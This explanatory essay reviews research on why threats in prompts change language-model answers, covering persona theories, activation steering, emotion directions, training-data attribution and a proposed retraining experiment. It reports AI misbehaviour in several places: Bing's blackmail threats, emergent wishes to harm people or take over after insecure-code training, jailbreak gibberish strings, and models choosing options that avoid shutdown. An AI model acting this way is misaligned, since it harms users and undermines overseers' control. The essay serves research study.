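Also in 2022, a writer who goes by janus published *Simulators*, an essay about GPT-3 and similar models. It distinguishes the simulator, a trained network that can continue any text, from the simulacra, the characters and things that appear in the text. The essay compares the network to the laws of physics, which govern everything a student does in an exam but aren't judged by the student's grade. Similarly, a wrong answer may come from the character a prompt set up, and a different prompt may get the right answer from the same network.

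The essay also proposes a "prediction orthogonality thesis", the idea that a model trained to predict can simulate agents with any goals and any level of competence, up to the limit of its own abilities. A better predictor is therefore better at imitating someone who lacks the skill for a task. If this is right, a threat can make an answer much worse than the network is capable of, but at best it brings out ability the network already has.

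Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, describe a chatbot as playing a part. The hidden text at the start of a conversation describes a helpful assistant, and the network continues as such a character would. They add that the network doesn't settle on one character in advance, and compare this to a game of twenty questions in which the chatbot has supposedly thought of an object. If the player gives up, asks for the answer and then regenerates the reply, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that fits all its earlier replies, because it never chose one. Similarly, many characters may fit a conversation so far, much as many sources share the weight in the mixture formula, and each new message rules some of them out.

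The user's messages are also part of the script, so a user can change the chatbot's role without meaning to. In February 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some users with blackmail and declared its love for others. Shanahan and colleagues attribute such episodes to stories in the training text, many of which feature rejected lovers or AI systems that attack humans to protect themselves. A user who threatens to delete a chatbot has written the opening of a story about an AI protecting itself.

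### The persona selection model

Those accounts were mainly about base models. In *The Persona Selection Model* (2026), Marks, Lindsey and Olah of Anthropic extend the idea to finished assistants. They argue that a model learns during pretraining to simulate many personas, based on the real people, fictional characters and AI systems in its training text. They also argue that post-training refines one persona, which they call the Assistant, and that users mainly interact with this persona. The Assistant's traits would then explain most of the system's behaviour.

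Marks and colleagues draw some of their evidence from surprising effects of further training. Models trained to write insecure code in response to simple requests also began to express a desire to harm people or take over the world. Marks and colleagues reason that a malicious character might put security holes in someone's code unasked, so the training makes a malicious Assistant more probable. If the training prompts explicitly ask for insecure code, writing it is no longer a sign of malice, and the wider misbehaviour does not appear. In another experiment, Berglund and colleagues trained a model on many paraphrases of the statement that an AI called Pangolin responds in German. When told to respond as Pangolin, the model used German, although it had never been trained on examples of Pangolin doing so.

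Assistants also describe themselves as if they were human. When asked why humans crave sugar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote about "our ancestors" and "our biology". A Claude model running a vending machine business told a customer it would deliver products in person, wearing a blazer and a red tie. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes expressed panic while playing Pokémon, and its reasoning tended to be worse at those times. Marks and colleagues know of nothing in Claude's post-training that directly rewards emotional language, and some of Gemini's outbursts seem to hurt its performance, so they think the most likely explanation is that the model predicts what a human in the Assistant's position would express. The panic is only correlated with worse reasoning, though, and a hard stretch of the game could cause both.

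Other behaviour doesn't resemble that of any plausible character. Models have stated that 9.11 is greater than 9.9 and miscounted the letter r in "strawberry". When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 concluded in its reasoning that the equation was correct, began its answer by saying it was incorrect, and then reversed itself. Automated searches have found strings of near-gibberish that make models comply with harmful requests, and it is hard to see why such a string would make a helpful person more willing to comply.

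Marks and colleagues attribute these cases to limits of the network, not to the character. An author who wrongly thinks that water boils at 50°C may give that line to a character who is supposed to be an expert. They compare adding the gibberish strings to getting the author drunk, which changes how the character is written. These explanations are reasonable, but they make the theory hard to refute, because it can attribute humanlike behaviour to the character and everything else to faulty simulation. Much of the evidence was also known before the 2026 paper, so the theory did not have to predict it. The gibberish strings are particularly relevant to threats because they suggest that added text, like formatting, can change an answer without implying anything about the character.

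### A threatened character

A threat implies someone making it and someone receiving it, and the reply comes from the recipient. People who are threatened may comply and take more care, or they may placate, panic, refuse or retaliate. The reaction affects the answer, since someone eager to placate might agree with a mistake in the question, and someone who refuses gives no answer.

The table uses an invented example to compare a threat that reads like an office email with one that reads like a thriller. In the example, the answer is right 70 per cent of the time without a threat.

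| Reaction | Accuracy after this reaction | Probability in office email | Probability in thriller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes more care | 80% | 80% | 30% |
| Placates | 60% | 10% | 30% |
| Panics | 50% | 5% | 25% |
| Refuses | 0% | 5% | 10% |
| Retaliates | 0% | 0% | 5% |
| Overall accuracy | | 72.5% | 54.5% |

The reactions and their accuracies are the same in both cases, but the office threat raises overall accuracy slightly and the thriller threat lowers it a lot. The probabilities of the reactions depend on what the threat resembles in the training text, on the rest of the conversation and on post-training, so the theory alone doesn't determine them. For example, Marks and colleagues suggest that a model may portray the Assistant as resentful if the Assistant appears to believe that people have mistreated it, and that this could lead to sabotage.

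This view gives good reason to expect that a threat will change the output, but not enough to predict whether the answer will improve. To predict that, researchers would need to know how the network represents the character in a particular conversation, which they can partly measure from the numbers inside the network.

### Activations and directions

A network's activations form a list of numbers for each token. A list of two numbers gives a point on a plane, and a list of several thousand gives a point in a space of several thousand dimensions. A direction in that space is also a list of numbers, $v$, which researchers usually scale to have length 1. To find how far the activations $h$ lie along $v$, they compute the projection $h \cdot v$ by multiplying the matching entries and adding up the results.

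For instance, if $h = (3, 1)$ and $v = (0.6, 0.8)$, the projection of $h$ onto $v$ is 3 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.6. Steering adds a multiple of $v$ to the activations. Adding $2v$ gives (4.2, 2.6), which raises the projection by 2 to 4.6. The part of $h$ at right angles to $v$ stays the same.

This is only useful if the network represents a concept such as fear along a consistent direction. Nobody designs networks to do so. Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024), in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, argue that next-token training encourages it. The logit of a token $y$ after a text $x$ is the dot product of a list $f(x)$ for the text and a list $g(y)$ for the token. With softmax at temperature 1, the log-odds of two tokens are therefore

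$$\log\frac{p(\text{king} \mid x)}{p(\text{queen} \mid x)} = f(x) \cdot \big(g(\text{king}) - g(\text{queen})\big)$$

Suppose that in every text that leaves gender open, the odds of "king" against "queen" equal the odds of "man" against "woman". Then $f(x)$ has the same dot product with $g(\text{king}) - g(\text{queen})$ as with $g(\text{man}) - g(\text{woman})$. The two differences must therefore be equal, except for any component perpendicular to $f(x)$ for all these texts. Gender then has a single direction, at least as far as we can tell from these texts.

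Odds rarely match so neatly in real language, so Jiang and colleagues add an argument about texts that make the value of the concept clear. If a text makes clear that the ruler is a woman, "king" should have a probability near zero. Softmax never gives exactly zero, so training keeps pushing the logits further apart. Many sets of weights could achieve this, but gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting weights in small steps, tends towards one in which the differences for all such pairs point in the same direction. They proved this for a simplified part of the training problem.

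In their simulations with three to seven yes-or-no concepts, the differences for the same concept had an average cosine similarity of at least 0.97, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. In LLaMA-2, the direction from French to Spanish sentences lined up better with related word pairs than with unrelated ones, though less closely than in the simulations. The theory concerns the last step before the logits and concepts with two clear values. Most experiments on personas and emotions look at earlier layers, so their results have to be judged without support from the theory.

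### Directions for characters

Marks and colleagues report that Chen and colleagues (2025) found directions in a model's activations for several character traits, including "evil", sycophancy and a tendency to make things up, and called them persona vectors. Adding one of these vectors to the activations produced the trait. Training data, system prompts and examples in the prompt could shift the activations along the same directions, which suggests that prompting and training partly work through the same representations. The "evil" vector could be broken down into more specific features, such as those for insults and conspiracy theories, which also activate on pretraining text about those subjects.

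In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for the Assistant persona in the activations of three open models. They had the models play 275 roles, from editor to ghost, and answer the same 240 questions in each, then averaged the activations for each role. These averages varied most along a line with evaluators, reviewers and consultants at one end and ghosts, bards and other fantastical figures at the other. The models' default persona was close to the evaluators' end. Lu and colleagues defined the Assistant Axis as the average for the default persona minus the average for all the roles.

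Steering away from the Assistant made the models more likely to write fully as the character they were told to play. When Qwen 3 32B was told to play an economist and asked where it came from, it normally wrote that it was a language model developed in China, but with this steering it wrote that it was born in São Paulo. Stronger steering often produced mystical or theatrical prose. Steering towards the Assistant greatly reduced harmful answers to prompts that asked the models to play harmful characters.

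Lu and colleagues also steered two base models along the axis as they continued openings such as "My job is to". Steering towards the Assistant end made the models write more often as therapists and consultants and less often as people with a religious purpose. The axis therefore already had a meaning before post-training, as we would expect from the persona selection model.

Lu and colleagues tested what moves a model along the axis by having other AI systems play users in conversations of up to 15 turns. The models stayed near the Assistant end in conversations about coding or writing, but moved away from it in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical ones about the nature of AI. The meaning of the user's latest message explained 53 to 77 per cent of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis. Messages revealing emotional distress were among those that moved the reply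 furthest from the Assistant end.

A threat also adds emotion to a conversation, so it might have a similar effect to an expression of distress, though the two call for different replies. Lu and colleagues tested activation capping, which stops the projection onto this axis from falling below a typical Assistant value. It cut harmful answers to the role-playing prompts by nearly 60 per cent, while performance on tests of knowledge, mathematics, instruction following and emotional intelligence stayed about the same. This suggests that small shifts along the axis affect a model's conduct more than its accuracy on ordinary questions.

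### Directions for emotions

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs "Feel"?*, studied how Llama-3.2-3B, a small model, expresses anger, sadness, happiness, fear, surprise and disgust. They used 480 descriptions of everyday events, covering a good, a neutral and a bad outcome for each of 160 situations. None contained explicit emotion words. They instructed the model to reply to each description six times, once for each emotion.

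The activations for the six emotions began to form separate clusters at layer 9 of 28. By layer 12, anger was close to disgust and sadness was close to fear, while happiness and surprise stood apart. These clusters show how the model represents an emotion it has been told to express, so they are not evidence that a bad event by itself puts the model into a sad or fearful state.

To isolate each emotion, the researchers took the six sets of activations for the same event and subtracted their average, which removed what the replies had in common. Averaging the remainders over all events gave a direction for each emotion. They then took away the instruction and steered the model on new events:

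$$h \leftarrow h + 8\,\mathrm{RMS}(h)\,v$$

$\mathrm{RMS}(h)$ is the typical size of an entry in $h$. Since $h$ has 3,072 entries in this model, the push at each layer was about 14 per cent as long as $h$. The researchers applied it in layers 11 to 20, at the last token of the user's message. The replies expressed the intended emotion 91.22 per cent of the time. The rate was lowest for surprise, at 67.71 per cent.

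Wang and colleagues looked for the parts of the network that produce these directions. Within each layer they ranked the neurons (single units of the network) and the attention heads (which carry information from earlier tokens to later ones). Switching off the top two to four neurons per layer sharply reduced the emotion's projection, and switching off many more had comparatively little further effect. For each emotion they assembled a "circuit" of about 560 neurons and heads across the network. Adjusting the circuit produced the intended emotion 99.65 per cent of the time.

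The results were much weaker on Qwen2.5-7B. The table shows how often replies to new events expressed the intended emotion, averaged over the six emotions.

| Method | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction in the prompt | 99.0% | 91.7% |
| Steering | 91.2% | 32.5% |
| Circuit control | 99.7% | 66.2% |

On Qwen, steering worked more than 92 per cent of the time for happiness and surprise but less than 5 per cent of the time for the other four emotions. Circuit control did better at twice the strength used on Llama, but still produced anger only 18 per cent of the time. The researchers suspect that safety training makes the model resist negative emotions. The model can still write anger, since a simple instruction produced it 96 per cent of the time.

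The evidence for the attention heads is also weaker on Qwen. For five of the six emotions, switching off one random head per layer reduced the emotion's projection more than switching off the top-ranked head did. The evidence for the neurons is much clearer, since random neurons had almost no effect.

The scores measure tone, because another language model, GPT-4o-mini, judged whether each reply had the right emotional style. The researchers checked its judgments. Even on Llama, circuit control scored less than one percentage point higher than asking for the emotion. Circuit control is mainly useful as evidence of how the network produces that tone.

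Reichman, Avsian and Heck (2025), in *Emotions Where Art Thou*, studied how models represent the emotion in a text they read. They found emotion directions in three families of open models using neutral sentences rewritten to express various emotions, and checked them against eight collections of human writing, including Reddit comments, Hindi stories and old German plays. The average direction for each emotion was similar in the rewritten and human texts, with cosine similarities of 0.83 to 0.94. The main line of variation ran roughly from pleasant to unpleasant emotions. Base models had this structure too, so it probably comes from pretraining.

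Averages can be similar even when individual cases vary a lot. Classifiers that used these directions to identify the emotion of a single human text were right only 39 to 47 per cent of the time, which is better than chance but far from a reliable reading of a model's state.

Reichman and colleagues found that about 75 per cent of the neurons in each layer of Llama-3.1-8B could distinguish a given emotion from the others. This result and the finding of a handful of important neurons in Llama-3.2-3B could both be right, because a neuron can respond to an emotion without having much influence on what the model writes.

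They also trained a small add-on network to change which emotion the model identified in a text. For English texts, the network raised the rate at which Llama named the target emotion from 9 to 83 per cent. This result concerns the emotion that a model attributes to someone else's words. An angry threat might activate the anger direction only because the user sounds angry, while the character who replies could be calm or frightened. A researcher who measured anger in the activations would have to find out whether it was the user's or the character's.

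### From fear to a wrong answer

To show that a threat changes accuracy through simulated emotion, researchers would need to show that the threat moves the model's activations along an emotion direction just before it replies, that this movement changes how many answers are right, and that cancelling the movement removes the threat's effect. The experiments on Llama and Qwen used instructions and steering to produce emotion, and they scored the emotional style of the output. Those scores don't measure accuracy, because an angry or fearful answer to an arithmetic problem can still contain the right number.

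Steering may also change the activations in ways that an ordinary prompt does not. If steering a model towards fear made it worse at arithmetic, the cause might be fear, or any similar change to the activations might disrupt the calculation. A fair test would compare the result with steering of the same size in random directions, and would shift the activations only as far as real threats do.

None of this shows that a model feels anything. A network needs some representation of fear to write a frightened character in a novel, and researchers could find and steer that representation in the same way. *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica* (2024) treats a simple chatbot's professed desire for self-preservation as "mere" role play, because the chatbot has no self to preserve. The paper allows that this could become less clear for systems with longer lifetimes and lasting memories. Marks and colleagues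 consider it plausible but highly uncertain that AI systems have conscious experiences. Their theory doesn't depend on the answer, since a model can predict what a frightened character would write whether or not the model feels anything.

### Goals that belong to no character

The main objection to the persona selection model is that an assistant may have goals or computations that don't belong to any character. Reinforcement learning, which rewards successful behaviour, has trained networks from random weights to play chess and Go at a superhuman level without any human games to imitate. These networks pursue a goal without simulating a person. Post-training also uses reward, so it might create something similar in a language model.

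Marks and colleagues describe a range of possibilities for whether the network has its own aims. At one extreme, it is like a shoggoth, an alien creature from horror fiction, that has aims of its own and wears the Assistant as a mask. At the other, it is like an operating system that runs the character and has no aims. In between, the network may contain a simple router that learns which character to use in each situation.

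They illustrate the router with two characters, Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, who knows about events only up to 2020. If developers trained a model to deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics, it could learn to portray Alice as a liar or to switch to Bob whenever the subject came up. If it switched to Bob, the system would mislead the user even though neither character was lying. In the same way, a model could learn to switch to a soothing character after a threat because soothing replies earned more reward, and studying any one character would not reveal that rule.

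There is reason to think characters still explain most of an assistant's behaviour. Pretraining has produced the ability to simulate people with goals, and reusing that ability is probably easier than learning goal-directed behaviour from nothing. Studies that compare models before and after post-training also find that most of their internal features carry over. In one study, less than 1 per cent of the features were specific to the post-trained model, although some such features concern refusals and questions about the model's own emotions. Marks and colleagues expect that much more post-training could weaken the case for this view.

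One of their experiments shows that an assistant's preferences can affect text outside its own turns. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message in which a user was about to flip a coin to decide between a dice problem, a task Claude favours, and a plan to poison a city's water supply. The message broke off just before the result. The model gave an 88 per cent probability to the side that led to the dice problem and 1 per cent to the other side. The preference held across 50 versions of the test, while the base model usually gave the two sides about equal probability.

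This rules out the simplest view, in which the post-trained model is a neutral predictor that expresses the Assistant's preferences only when the Assistant is speaking. Other explanations remain possible. The network may have preferences of its own, the Assistant's traits may carry over to other characters, or the model may have learned to predict stories that go the way the Assistant would like. Since the base model showed no such preference, the effect must come from post-training. The same comparison would help explain the effect of threats. If a threat changes the post-trained model's answers but not the base model's, the pretraining text alone is unlikely to be the cause.

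## How far the effect comes from the training text

A popular explanation of why threats work is that people tend to give in to them, so threats in written text are often followed by compliance, and a model trained on that text complies too. Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2025) reasoned similarly in *Call Me A Jerk* that wording which often comes before a "yes" in human text could make a model more likely to agree to a request.

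This explanation combines three claims, and each needs its own evidence.

| Claim | Evidence needed | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| The pattern exists in the text | A count of what follows threats and what follows plain requests in a training corpus | Apparently no published count |
| The model learned the pattern | A base model's probabilities after threats, compared with the count | Apparently no such comparison |
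| The pattern drives the assistant's reply | Retraining on text without the pattern, to see whether the replies change | Experiments on facts, grammar and AI behaviour, but apparently not on threats |

The count has to include plain requests as well as threats, because characters could comply with most threats and still comply less often than they do with plain requests. For example, if characters in the training text complied with 60 per cent of threats and 80 per cent of polite requests, most threats would lead to compliance, but a model that had learned both figures would comply less often when threatened. Such a gap is plausible because heroes in fiction often defy threats, while writers rarely build a scene around an ordinary request.

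Compliance is also different from accuracy. Someone who gives in to a demand to solve an equation may still get it wrong. If a model has learned to link threats with compliance, we would expect it to refuse less often when threatened. We would expect better answers only if the training text also showed threatened people doing better work.

Some evidence suggests that models respond to the form of a threat as well as its content. In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) wrote 101 scenarios in which someone threatens the person an AI agent works for. In one example, a rival threatens to spend $100 on negative advertising unless a business leaves the local market. Each scenario also had a version in which the threatened action has no bearing on the agent's goals. The models often gave in to these threats too. The researchers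 suggested that threats in the pretraining data might explain this, but they didn't test the idea. The models could also have misjudged the harm, or post-training could have made them too accommodating.

### Copying, patterns and new cases

Training text can affect an answer in several ways. A model may copy a passage, such as a famous line from a gangster film. It may reproduce a statistical pattern, producing each reaction to a threat about as often as it appears in similar text. Or it may generalise, applying what it learned to a case with no close match, such as a threat to delete a chatbot over a spreadsheet. The popular explanation mostly depends on generalisation, because the people in older text were threatening other people, not chatbots.

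Simple statistics account for much of what base models do. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) covers more than 1,400 checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training) from models with 14 million to 12 billion weights. Three measures explained up to 98 per cent of the variation in the models' behaviour on individual words: a word's overall frequency, how often it follows the few words before it, and how close its meaning is to the context. But most words in a text are easy to predict from such clues, and whether an answer is right may depend on a single word that they don't explain.

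In *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), McCoy and colleagues argued that many of a model's strengths and weaknesses come from its training as a next-word predictor. They expected models to do better when the right answer is probable text, even on purely mechanical tasks. GPT-4 decoded a simple cipher correctly 51 per cent of the time when the answer was a probable sequence of words, and 13 per cent when it was improbable. They also considered it remarkable that a next-word predictor can decode a cipher at all.

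The same researchers repeated the tests in 2024 on o1, an OpenAI model trained to reason at length before it answers. It did much better than earlier models, especially on rare versions of common tasks, but it still did better when the answer was probable text than when it was improbable. These results show that text statistics can influence an answer even when the task has only one correct solution. They don't show how large the effect is today, because neither GPT-4 nor o1 is a current model.

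Evidence is mixed on whether models can learn a pattern from related text alone. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which Misra and Mahowald removed phrases such as "a beautiful five days" from the training text. The models still learned the construction, because related phrases remained. In an experiment by Oba and colleagues, models learned how to use an invented word from direct examples but not from indirect ones. If models learn to react to threats the way they learned the construction in the first experiment, removing every threat from the training text might not remove the reaction, because orders, warnings and deadlines would remain.

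### Searching a corpus and tracing an output

Anyone can search the training text of a fully open model. *What's in My Big Data?* describes software that counts and finds phrases in more than 35 terabytes of text on one standard compute node. The paper applies it to ten corpora used to train popular language models.

How often names appear together in the training text can help explain which facts a model fails to learn. Sindlinger and colleagues searched a training corpus of 5.6 billion tokens for the names in 7,731 facts, such as that Warsaw is the capital of Poland. Only 601 of the facts had names that appeared together at least ten times. The model they trained on this corpus got 3.6 per cent of all the facts right, but 18.8 per cent of those 601.

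Two names can appear together in a text that never states the fact connecting them, and a keyword search for threats would be similarly unreliable. Many sentences containing "or else" are not threats, and real threats often don't contain those words. For a useful count, people or a reliable classifier would have to judge both the threat and the reaction to it.

*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that takes an answer from one of the open OLMo models and finds the longest stretches that appear word for word in that model's training data. For the largest model, it searches 3.2 billion documents, or 4.6 trillion tokens, in about 4.5 seconds per answer. When OLMo correctly solved a competition problem, the system found in the post-training data one of the model's calculations, that there are 210 ways to choose 4 things from 10.

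The training documents that match an answer are often only loosely relevant to it. Another language model rated their relevance from 0 to 3, giving the top document for each answer an average of 1.82 and the top five an average of 1.50. Liu and colleagues warn that a match doesn't mean the document caused the output. The answer may share a common phrase with thousands of documents, or the model may have learned the same thing from text with different wording.

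Small changes to a text can also hide its true source. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) describes a test of OLMoTrace on code in which some names had been changed. Each new name breaks up the matching text. For passages longer than 15 tokens, OLMoTrace scored about 30 to 45 percentage points below a rival method on a measure of how high the true source ranked.

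Tracing a model's output to its training text is good at detecting copying but poor at detecting more abstract influences. If a model solves an equation more carefully when threatened because it learned from novels that characters obey kidnappers, its answer needn't share any phrases with those novels.

### Influence functions

Influence functions are a way to look for causes that share no wording with the output. They estimate how a model's loss on a particular output would change if developers removed one training example and trained the model again. For a training example $z$ and an output $z'$, the score is

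$$I(z, z') = \nabla L(z')^{\top} H^{-1} \nabla L(z)$$

The gradient $\nabla L(z)$ gives the rate at which the loss on $z$ changes with each weight. The matrix $H$ describes how the average training loss curves around the final weights. If an example has a large positive score, removing it should make the output less probable.

The simplest version ignores the curvature and takes the dot product of the two gradients. In a network with two weights, suppose the output has the gradient (1, 2). A training example with the gradient (2, 1) scores 1 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 4, which is positive, so learning from it also lowers the loss on the output. An example with the gradient (2, −1) scores zero. Real networks have billions of weights, so researchers who include the curvature have to approximate $H$.

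Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, applied the method to models with up to 52 billion weights. They found that a training example had almost no influence when its key phrases came in the opposite order from those in the prompt and the model's response. If this also holds for threats, a sentence like "she paid up because he had threatened her" may have little effect on what a model writes after a threat, because the sentence mentions the compliance first. A count of threats in the training text should therefore record whether each threat comes before or after the compliance.

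It isn't clear how far to trust these scores. In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) found that influence functions performed poorly in most settings. This is partly because the approximations introduce errors. A more fundamental reason is that a change in a model's weights doesn't always correspond to a change in its behaviour.

Sindlinger and colleagues tested the method on examples whose effect they could check. They trained small models with and without the sentences that show a certain point of grammar. One point was the use of words like "anymore", which fit in "I'm not playing anymore" but not in "I'm playing anymore". The largest model chose the right sentence 86 per cent of the time. When trained without those sentences, it scored 54 per cent, close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing, so it had learned the rule from them.

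The next measure was the share of the ten most influential sentences for each output that came from the relevant set. The best results ranged from 86 per cent for sentences like "There are few cars" to 30 per cent for words like "himself". A standard keyword search got a perfect score on "himself". For facts, the share was at most 35 per cent. In a model trained on Wikipedia, 19 per cent of the most influential sentences for a fact mentioned both names, while 66 per cent mentioned just one.

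Many of the other influential sentences were still related to the output. "The boy hurt his knee", for instance, could help a model learn "the boy hurt himself". If the output were a reply to a threat, the list of influential examples would probably also mix threats with commands, apologies and other related text. Researchers could use the list to choose what to remove from the training text, but they would have to retrain the model to find out whether removing it changes the reply.

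### Retraining on altered text

*Rewriting History* (Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues, 2025) describes a general method for such experiments. A researcher picks something a model learned between two checkpoints, finds the documents it might have learned this from, alters them and repeats that part of the training. This takes far less compute than training a new model from the start.

To stop OLMo 2 models with 1 billion and 7 billion weights from learning certain facts, researchers replaced every training document that mentioned both names in a fact, such as "Paris" and "France". Accuracy on those facts fell, but it stayed 31 to 67 percentage points above the score from always giving the most common answer. Replacing every document that mentioned either name completely stopped the models from learning those facts, but required changing 17 to 44 per cent of the documents.

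For more complex questions, the researchers used keyword search to find the relevant training documents. Replacing those documents cut the 7-billion-weight model's accuracy from 85 to 47 per cent on questions it had just learned to answer in MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. That was still above the 27 per cent it would have scored by always choosing the most common answer, so other text had taught the model some of the same things.

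Nadkarni and colleagues also swapped "he" and "she" in documents that mentioned stereotyped professions, which reduced the models' tendency to link each profession with one gender. This is closer to what an experiment on threats would need, because it reverses an association and leaves most of the text alone. They found that repeating the same training on the same data gave slightly different models, so a single retrained model is weak evidence for a small effect.

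### Adding stories about AI

A threat to a chatbot resembles a scene from a story about AI, so it matters whether such stories affect how assistants behave. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained four models with 6.9 billion weights on about 550 billion tokens each. They trained one on ordinary web text and another on text with most discussion of AI removed. For the other two, they added about 1 per cent of synthetic documents to the ordinary text, including news articles, research papers and science fiction. These documents showed AI systems behaving badly in high-stakes situations for one model and behaving well for the other.

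The researchers then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it 4,174 questions with two options each. The bad option would help an AI achieve a wide range of goals, for example by letting it avoid shutdown. The synthetic documents covered situations like those in 2,671 of the questions, and the researchers held back the other 1,503. The table shows how often each base model chose the bad option.

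| Training text | Questions covered by the documents | Questions held back |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Bad behaviour by AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Good behaviour by AI added | 9% | 6% |

The fall from 40 to 6 per cent on the held-back questions is better evidence that the model generalised than the fall from 45 to 9 per cent on the covered questions, because the training text included roughly 2,800 documents on good behaviour for each covered question. The stories of bad behaviour had a much smaller effect on the covered questions and none on the held-back ones.

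All four models then went through the same post-training. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on ordinary text chose the bad option 34 per cent of the time on the covered questions, while the model trained on extra good behaviour chose it 9 per cent of the time. The model trained on extra bad behaviour ended up better than the one trained on ordinary text, so an effect in a base model can change direction during post-training.

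Tice and colleagues trained each version only once and measured choices between two written options, which may differ from what a model does in a long task. Still, their study is direct evidence that descriptions of AI in pretraining text can change an assistant's choices, though we can't infer from it how an assistant would react to a threat.

How a document presents its subject may matter as much as the events in it. *Assert, don't describe* (2026) found that training a model on documents that made moral judgments changed its later reasoning about animal welfare more than training it on vivid descriptions of the same situations. By analogy, a web page that asserts that threats improve a chatbot's answers might influence a model more than many scenes in which a character gives in to a threat.

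### Adding a character from the start

In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) added first-person comments in the assistant's voice to about 10 per cent of the pretraining documents. They wrote a constitution, a list of values for the assistant, and had another model write the comments. In each one, the model reflected on the text so far in light of the constitution. A special marker for the assistant preceded each comment. The comments averaged 53 tokens and made up about half a per cent of the training text.

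They compared models that saw the comments throughout pretraining with models that saw the same comments only near the end. All had the same post-training. The advantage of starting early grew with scale:

| Test | 1.7 billion weights, 100 billion tokens | 3 billion weights, 500 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding the risky choice in new moral dilemmas | about 4 points | 19 points |
| Following the constitution on hard questions | about 7 points | 14 points |

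Jailbreaks are prompts designed to make a model comply with harmful requests. Models that saw the comments only near the end of training resisted jailbreaks at least as well as models that saw the comments from early on.

Another of their experiments shows that a pattern from pretraining can reach an assistant's replies. The post-training examples often cited articles of the constitution by number. Minder and colleagues removed every example that cited a particular article, then gave the finished model prompts that would normally call for it. The model that had seen the comments throughout pretraining still cited the missing article at 21 per cent of its usual rate, averaged over five articles. An ordinary model never cited it, so the citations must have come from pretraining.

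The 21 per cent also means that most of the behaviour disappeared once post-training stopped reinforcing it. Similarly, the gain on moral dilemmas appeared only when the post-training examples matched the style of the comments. The researchers call this link persona binding and think their results support the persona selection model. On this evidence, what a model learned about threats in pretraining could affect an assistant, but post-training would largely determine how much.

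Tice and colleagues found that adding stories in the last 1 per cent of base model training worked nearly as well as adding them throughout. After post-training, the models made bad choices 15.2 per cent of the time with the late stories and 13.2 per cent with stories throughout. This seems to conflict with the finding that starting early helps. The two groups added different kinds of text and used different tests, so the best time to add text may depend on what it is meant to change.

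Some of an assistant's behaviour comes from post-training, not from pretraining text. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* describes a model that complied with harmful requests if the prompt also contained a distraction. The researchers found a direction in the model's activations for this behaviour and looked for post-training examples that pointed the same way. In each of the five closest matches, the prompt was harmful or explicit, and the training rewarded the answer that complied over the one that refused. If an assistant gives in to threats, examples like these could be the cause.

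### Charged words

Filtering the training text can change a model's probabilities without making it refuse anything. *Research Reveals AI Models Show 'Flinch' Effect in Word Probability Allocation*, a summary by llmmadness, describes a 2026 comparison of seven pretrained models from five laboratories. Models pretrained on text filtered for safety assigned charged words only a fraction of the probability that models trained on open data did. The researchers noticed the gap when a supposedly uncensored model they were trying to train to imitate a White House press secretary kept avoiding the words she used.

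Models from different laboratories also differ in size and in the sources of their text, among other things, so the comparison doesn't show that filtering is the cause. If filtering does have this effect, it matters for threats, because filters may remove a lot of violent and abusive text. A count from an unfiltered corpus could then be a poor guide to what a commercial model learned.

### A test for threats

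Researchers could test all three claims about threats in a single project on an open model such as OLMo, whose training text is public. They would first find many thousands of threats in that text and classify what follows each one, for example as compliance, refusal, panic or retaliation. They would do the same for plain requests for similar things. They would also record whether the threatened person does the task well, where the text makes that clear.

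Suppose, with invented numbers, that people in the training text comply with 600 of 1,000 threats and 450 of 1,000 plain requests. The odds of compliance are 1.5 after a threat and 0.82 after a request, so a threat multiplies the odds by about 1.8. To test whether the base model learned this pattern, researchers would take passages it didn't see in training, cut them off just after the threat or request, have the model continue each one many times, and classify the continuations in the same way. If the model learned the pattern, people should comply in about 60 per cent of the continuations after a threat and 45 per cent after a request.

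The researchers would then retrain the model on altered versions of the text. In one version they would remove the reactions to threats, and in another they would rewrite those reactions to swap compliance and refusal. In a control version they would make the same number of changes to unrelated passages. Because training runs differ randomly, they would do several runs on each version, then apply the same post-training to every resulting model.

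The alterations to the training text could be quite precise. To make models worse at medicine, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens instead of whole documents in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*. This did less damage to other abilities than removing whole documents, and a model would need about 7,000 times as much computing power to make up for the loss in medicine. In the same way, researchers could remove a character's reaction to a threat and keep the rest of the novel.

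Finally, they would give every base model and every assistant the same tasks in three versions: with a threat, with a neutral addition of similar length, and with nothing added. The effect of the threat is the difference in results between the first two versions.

| Effect of threats in the base model | Effect of threats in the assistant | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Shrinks or reverses | Shrinks or reverses | The pattern in the text drives the reply |
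| Shrinks or reverses | Stays the same | The assistant's reaction comes from post-training |
| Stays the same | Stays the same | Related text, post-training or quirks of the network produce the reaction |

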